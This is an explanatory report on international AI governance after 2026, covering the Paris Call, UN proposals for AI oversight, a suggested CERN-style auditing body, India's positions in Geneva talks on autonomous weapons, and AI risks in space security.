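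The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories, including France, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names only six. Neither list includes India, the United States or China, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

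The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and share information about serious incidents. The risks they set out to reduce include loss of control and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Their public repository of tests would resemble the Trusted AI Commons but focus explicitly on severe dangers.

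The Paris Call relies on existing bodies rather than creating a watchdog. One of these is the network of safety institutes, which has dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The signatories promised only to explore whether a further mechanism for sharing information about incidents would help. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it was too weak.

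UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. He urged governments to agree on a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and back it with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He cannot compel any state to join such a framework.

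India supports international talks while keeping its freedom to act. In July, Kirti Vardhan Singh called the UN the appropriate place to reach consensus on AI governance, according to the news agency ANI's *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026). In response to the September debate, Jaishankar, the foreign minister, insisted that governments must not sideline the concerns of the Global South, according to Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion* (2026). Days later he defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" in a speech covered by Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026). In November, India joined an American-led pact on AI infrastructure, supply chains and technology security, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026).

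Bharadwaj based his judgement on the United States, where it still holds, but it no longer describes the wider group of governments that depend on frontier models without building them. Several of these governments now want some form of international verification, including African countries whose interests he wanted the next summit to serve.

### His proposals for Geneva

Bharadwaj suggested two tasks for Switzerland, which he considers well placed because of its neutrality and the many international organisations it hosts. It could lead a discussion of what security and trustworthiness should mean for everyone, turn these principles into norms and find out whether countries can build the capacity to comply with them. It could also open talks on an institution modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to audit AI models independently for the whole world.

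The proposed institution would address a shortage of access to tools for evaluating AI models. Evaluation takes money and computing power, and Bharadwaj notes that large technology companies and state-backed institutes do much of it. He wants developing countries and start-ups to have the tools as well. The audits would be "contextual" as well as scientific, which presumably means auditors would test a model in the languages and settings where people use it.

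CERN is a useful comparison for the cost. Its members jointly pay for machines that few of them could afford alone, and their scientists share the results. The comparison fails on access, because CERN owns its accelerators, while an auditing laboratory would need to examine models that belong to private companies, most of them in countries that might not join. Atomic inspectors can enter nuclear sites because states have accepted agreements that let them in. Bharadwaj doesn't explain how the laboratory would get access to developers' models, and his 2024 essay didn't either.

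He also does not say who would pay, which countries would belong or whether an unfavourable audit would have consequences. An institution that only publishes its findings could still be useful, especially to governments deciding which systems to buy. It might also be politically feasible because it would not require the powers that the United States rejects. Parts of the idea have since gained support. The leaders who signed the September statement wanted countries in all regions to have access to "trusted evaluation", and the Paris signatories wanted to make evaluation methods and results easier to obtain across regions.

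The Swiss government's plans for the 2027 Geneva summit fit his suggestion about trust better than his suggestion about audits. The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its announced priorities are to use AI for innovation and social progress and to develop it reliably and responsibly. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, will carry out the plans. Her experience suits a discussion of a shared laboratory, but the government chose her because she had led a complex international scientific institution, and it did not announce a plan to found another.

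Switzerland also shares his interest in poorer countries. Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, said in July that the participation of developing countries would be one of the Geneva summit's main themes, and that AI governance had to work in practice. In October the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, called India a key partner for the summit and backed equitable access to AI's benefits, as Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026) reports. The summit is on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), five months before the deadline Guterres proposed for a global framework.

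## What part does he see for India in rules on military AI?

Governments have also been arguing about autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. Bharadwaj and Charukeshi Bhatt wrote two essays on those talks in 2024. They see India's part as keeping the talks in a forum that the military powers accept, and steering them towards a public pledge before any treaty. The forum has survived, but by December 2026 it had produced neither a pledge nor a treaty.

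### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

Bhatt and Bharadwaj use a definition of autonomous weapons that covers drones that search an area and attack whatever matches a target profile, but not drones that a pilot steers onto a target.

States disagree about the details of the definition, which determines what a ban would cover. In 2018 China described these weapons as completely autonomous and impossible to stop once deployed. In 2022 Russia called them prospective weapons that did not yet exist on the battlefield. A ban based on either description would cover almost no weapon now in use. A group of mostly Latin American countries proposed a much wider definition, based on whether the machine itself performs the "critical functions" of identifying and engaging a target.

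The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. It has five protocols, and its parties, which numbered 127 in February 2024, can add more. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons, which any of them can join. The GGE decides by consensus, so a single party can block a proposal. India chaired the group in 2017 and 2018.

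In 2019 the GGE issued eleven guiding principles, which are not legally binding. They confirm that international humanitarian law, the rules on how wars may be fought, applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

By 2023 many countries also favoured a "two-tier" approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. This is less of an agreement than it seems, because using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already illegal. The harder question is what else to ban. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with any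 that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a new CCW protocol and warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that the people who use an autonomous weapon probably will not know whom or what it will strike.

### What India wants

India wants the GGE to remain the forum for these talks. In December 2023 it voted against a General Assembly resolution that asked the UN secretary-general to collect states' views on autonomous weapons and put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2024. India said this would duplicate the GGE's work. Bhatt and Bharadwaj report the result as 152 to five, with eleven abstentions. They seem to have combined two votes, since five states opposed the draft in committee that autumn but only four, including India and Russia, appear to have opposed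 it in the full Assembly.

India also considers existing humanitarian law sufficient, because it regulates a weapon's effects and not the technology inside it. Bharadwaj and Bhatt illustrate this with lasers, which armies still use although a CCW protocol prohibits blinding laser weapons. But the example supports the case for a treaty at least as much, because states adopted a new binding protocol to outlaw blinding lasers, and supporters of a treaty want the same for some autonomous weapons.

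India considers a binding treaty premature while states cannot agree on what it would regulate. It cites its own draft convention on terrorism, which it tabled at the UN in 1996 and which states have still not adopted because they cannot define "international terrorism". For now, India prefers a politically binding instrument based on the eleven principles. This would be a public, high-level commitment without legal force, and governments would write national policies to carry it out. India also objects to language that would stigmatise the technology, and argues that autonomy can make weapons more precise and reduce human error.

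*India and the Global LAWS Debates*, an undated essay from MP-IDSA, a defence think tank in New Delhi, gives the security reasons more plainly. China is building autonomy into its forces, Pakistan has nuclear weapons, and India does not want a legal framework that favours countries with better technology. India stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the convention banning anti-personnel mines for similar reasons, but it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds all its members equally. This record suggests India could accept a treaty on autonomous weapons if it bound China and Pakistan to the same terms, although inspectors would struggle to verify what a weapon's software does.

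Bhatt and Bharadwaj add that autonomous systems could monitor remote borders and keep working when an enemy cuts communications. Their Indian examples are a system that dispenses countermeasures, another that tows artillery, and an uncrewed SeaGuardian aircraft that India sent to a hijacked ship in the Arabian Sea. They describe none of these as choosing and attacking human targets, so a ban on weapons that do would probably not cover them. The examples show that India has a use for military autonomy, but not that it needs lethal autonomous weapons.

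### The authors' own case

At the end of the February essay, Bharadwaj and Bhatt call India's choice of the GGE "convincing" because, they argue, it avoids a multiplicity of forums and builds on years of earlier work. They do not judge each of India's other positions this explicitly, but they often move from reporting India's case to arguing it themselves. For example, they write that states have already accepted human responsibility for these weapons, which weakens the case for new rules outside humanitarian law. Yet a state can hold a commander responsible for an attack without requiring anyone to check the target first, and much of the argument about "human control" concerns this difference.

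The August essay more cautiously lists factors that "could have driven" India's vote in the General Assembly, which are the authors' inferences rather than reasons the government gave. It also recommends a political instrument as a useful first step before a treaty.

They defend the GGE mainly by arguing that rules achieve little unless the states that build autonomous weapons accept them. Australia, China, Israel, Japan, Russia and the United States support holding these talks in the GGE. The General Assembly can act faster by majority vote, but its resolutions are often not binding. Human Rights Watch and the campaign groups Stop Killer Robots and Article 36 reply that states developing the weapons have used the GGE's consensus rule to stall.

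In 2026, the United States and Russia forced the removal of key safeguards from the proposed framework, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). One would have required humans to review targets selected by AI. This gave the critics a good example, because the two countries' participation was supposed to make the rules effective but weakened them.

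MP-IDSA expects a treaty made outside the CCW to have limited effect, because the main users of a weapon usually stay away from such agreements. Members can also leave, as several European countries did when they withdrew from the landmine ban over threats from Russia. But India's worry about stigma implies that a treaty could put some pressure even on countries that never sign it.

Bhatt and Bharadwaj also warn that parallel forums could produce competing rules and delay agreement. By 2024 Latin American, Caribbean and West African states had each issued their own calls for a treaty. Critics see these initiatives as a response to deadlock in the GGE, where a single government can hold up the rest. So far the evidence favors the critics, since the GGE still finished its work by consensus even though the General Assembly had taken up the subject.

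The paper cites space law, Bharadwaj's own field, as a precedent for its preferred sequence of a pledge first and a treaty later. A UN committee drafted a declaration of legal principles for outer space, the General Assembly adopted it in 1963, and the Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967. This shows that a voluntary text can lead to a binding one, but India was trying to keep the General Assembly out of the weapons talks. Almudena Azcárate Ortega, a space security specialist whom Bharadwaj interviewed in July 2026, also noted that the United States and the Soviet Union did most of the negotiating in the 1960s, and that agreement among 193 states is much harder. The GGE already has a voluntary text, the eleven principles, but no treaty has followed in the seven years since they appeared.

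### The decision of November 2026

The GGE's task was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. In February 2024 Bharadwaj and Bhatt expected this work to occupy 2024 and 2025, but it took until September 2026. In March 2026 the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said even non-binding elements were proving difficult to agree on. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that he also warned some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed.

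The group adopted its final report on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). The report contains the agreed elements and leaves their legal status open. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticises the report for not fully reflecting the progress states had made, but describes it as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Just before the final session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's text, 66 of them CCW parties.

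The decision then passed to the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Edwards reported that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument and about a dozen against. On 21 November the conference agreed to start developing rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding, and attributes the "watered-down" result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. AFP's account, in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), describes the same split between a majority that wanted binding rules and reluctant countries that have the technology.

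India's stance at the conference is unclear. The CCW works by consensus, so India at least did not block the decision. It had reasons to accept it, since the talks remain under the CCW and could still end in a political instrument, though they could also end in the binding protocol that India called premature.

The authors were right that the GGE would remain the main forum and could reach agreement with the military powers present. They hoped its earlier work would help states meet the demand for a legal instrument by 2026, but that did not happen. The GGE also did not produce the political declaration they recommended, which they thought might build momentum for a protocol. States have moved on to drafting rules without a declaration, though those rules may still be voluntary.

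Bharadwaj does not appear to have published an assessment of the November decision. Bhatt returned to the subject in a 2026 article, "Will a UN Treaty on Autonomous Weapons Arrive Too Late?", which Bharadwaj did not co-write.

### Voluntary pledges outside the convention

India prefers voluntary rules but has not signed the existing ones. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which covers uses such as logistics and decision-making as well as weapons. Fifty-four countries had endorsed it by March 2024, but India had not, although the declaration was the sort of high-level, non-binding commitment India wanted from the GGE.

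India also held back from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023 and are separate from the civilian AI summits. It endorsed neither the first summit's call to action nor the "Blueprint for Action" that 61 countries supported in Seoul in September 2024. *AI in Warfare*, from the Indian military think tank CENJOWS, calls this a "wait and watch" approach and recommends that India engage sooner, so that it helps write the rules instead of trying to change them afterwards, as it had to with nuclear agreements.

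At the third summit, in Spain in early 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final text, according to DICS's *Military AI Governance*. These current-affairs notes also refer to India's "strategic abstention", so India probably did not sign this time either, though the notes are weak evidence. The United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

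In August 2024, Bhatt and Bharadwaj argued that states reluctant to accept a treaty might still join a political instrument, and the US-led declaration seemed to support them. But China, which had endorsed the first summit's call to action, and the United States, which had endorsed the Seoul blueprint, both declined to sign the text of the summit in Spain. Their refusal is a problem for the argument, because it shows that making a text non-binding does not guarantee that the military powers will take part. Both countries endorsed the Delhi Declaration, another voluntary text, in February 2026, but it does not deal with weapons.

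India has been more willing to discuss military AI at the UN. In June 2026 it co-sponsored the first informal UN exchanges on the subject, which the General Assembly had called for the previous December. Kamaljeet Sehrawat, an Indian member of parliament, told the Assembly's disarmament committee about this in October. According to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026), Sehrawat also said India had developed a domestic framework for judging whether AI in defence is trustworthy, with principles including reliability, safety and transparency. India can present this as the kind of national policy that it wants a political declaration to encourage. It may still object to parallel talks on autonomous weapons, since the June exchanges covered military AI as a whole.

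### The interview on AI in space

In the July 2026 interview, Bharadwaj asks how AI is changing space security and whether existing treaties can govern it. His questions do not show which of Azcárate Ortega's views he shares.

Bharadwaj and Azcárate Ortega discuss the "black box" problem, in which operators know an AI system's inputs and outputs but not how it reached its decision. Azcárate Ortega finds this especially worrying in space, where operations are already hard to observe and rivals may misread them. Someone could also feed false data to the AI that steers a satellite and send it into debris or another spacecraft. No cases of this have been documented, but states recognise the danger.

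Liability for an accident of that kind would be difficult to determine. Under the Liability Convention, a state is liable for damage its space object causes on Earth even if it was not at fault, but for damage in space the claimant has to show fault. Several companies and governments may run one satellite together, and if another party operates an AI component, it is harder to establish who caused a collision.

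Azcárate Ortega thinks states can pursue voluntary and binding rules at the same time, or use one to prepare for the other. Bhatt and Bharadwaj had argued something similar about weapons. Azcárate Ortega also welcomes the move in space diplomacy from closed expert groups of up to twenty-five states to working groups that any UN member can join. The GGE on autonomous weapons is more open than those expert groups were, but only CCW parties can vote in it.

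Azcárate Ortega distinguishes a human "in the loop", who takes part at every step of a decision, from one "on the loop", who supervises from further away. AI can analyse a possible collision faster than people can, but it may not be able to calm a tense encounter between rival states. Azcárate Ortega wants a human either in or on the loop for actions that could escalate a conflict or lead to a dispute over liability.
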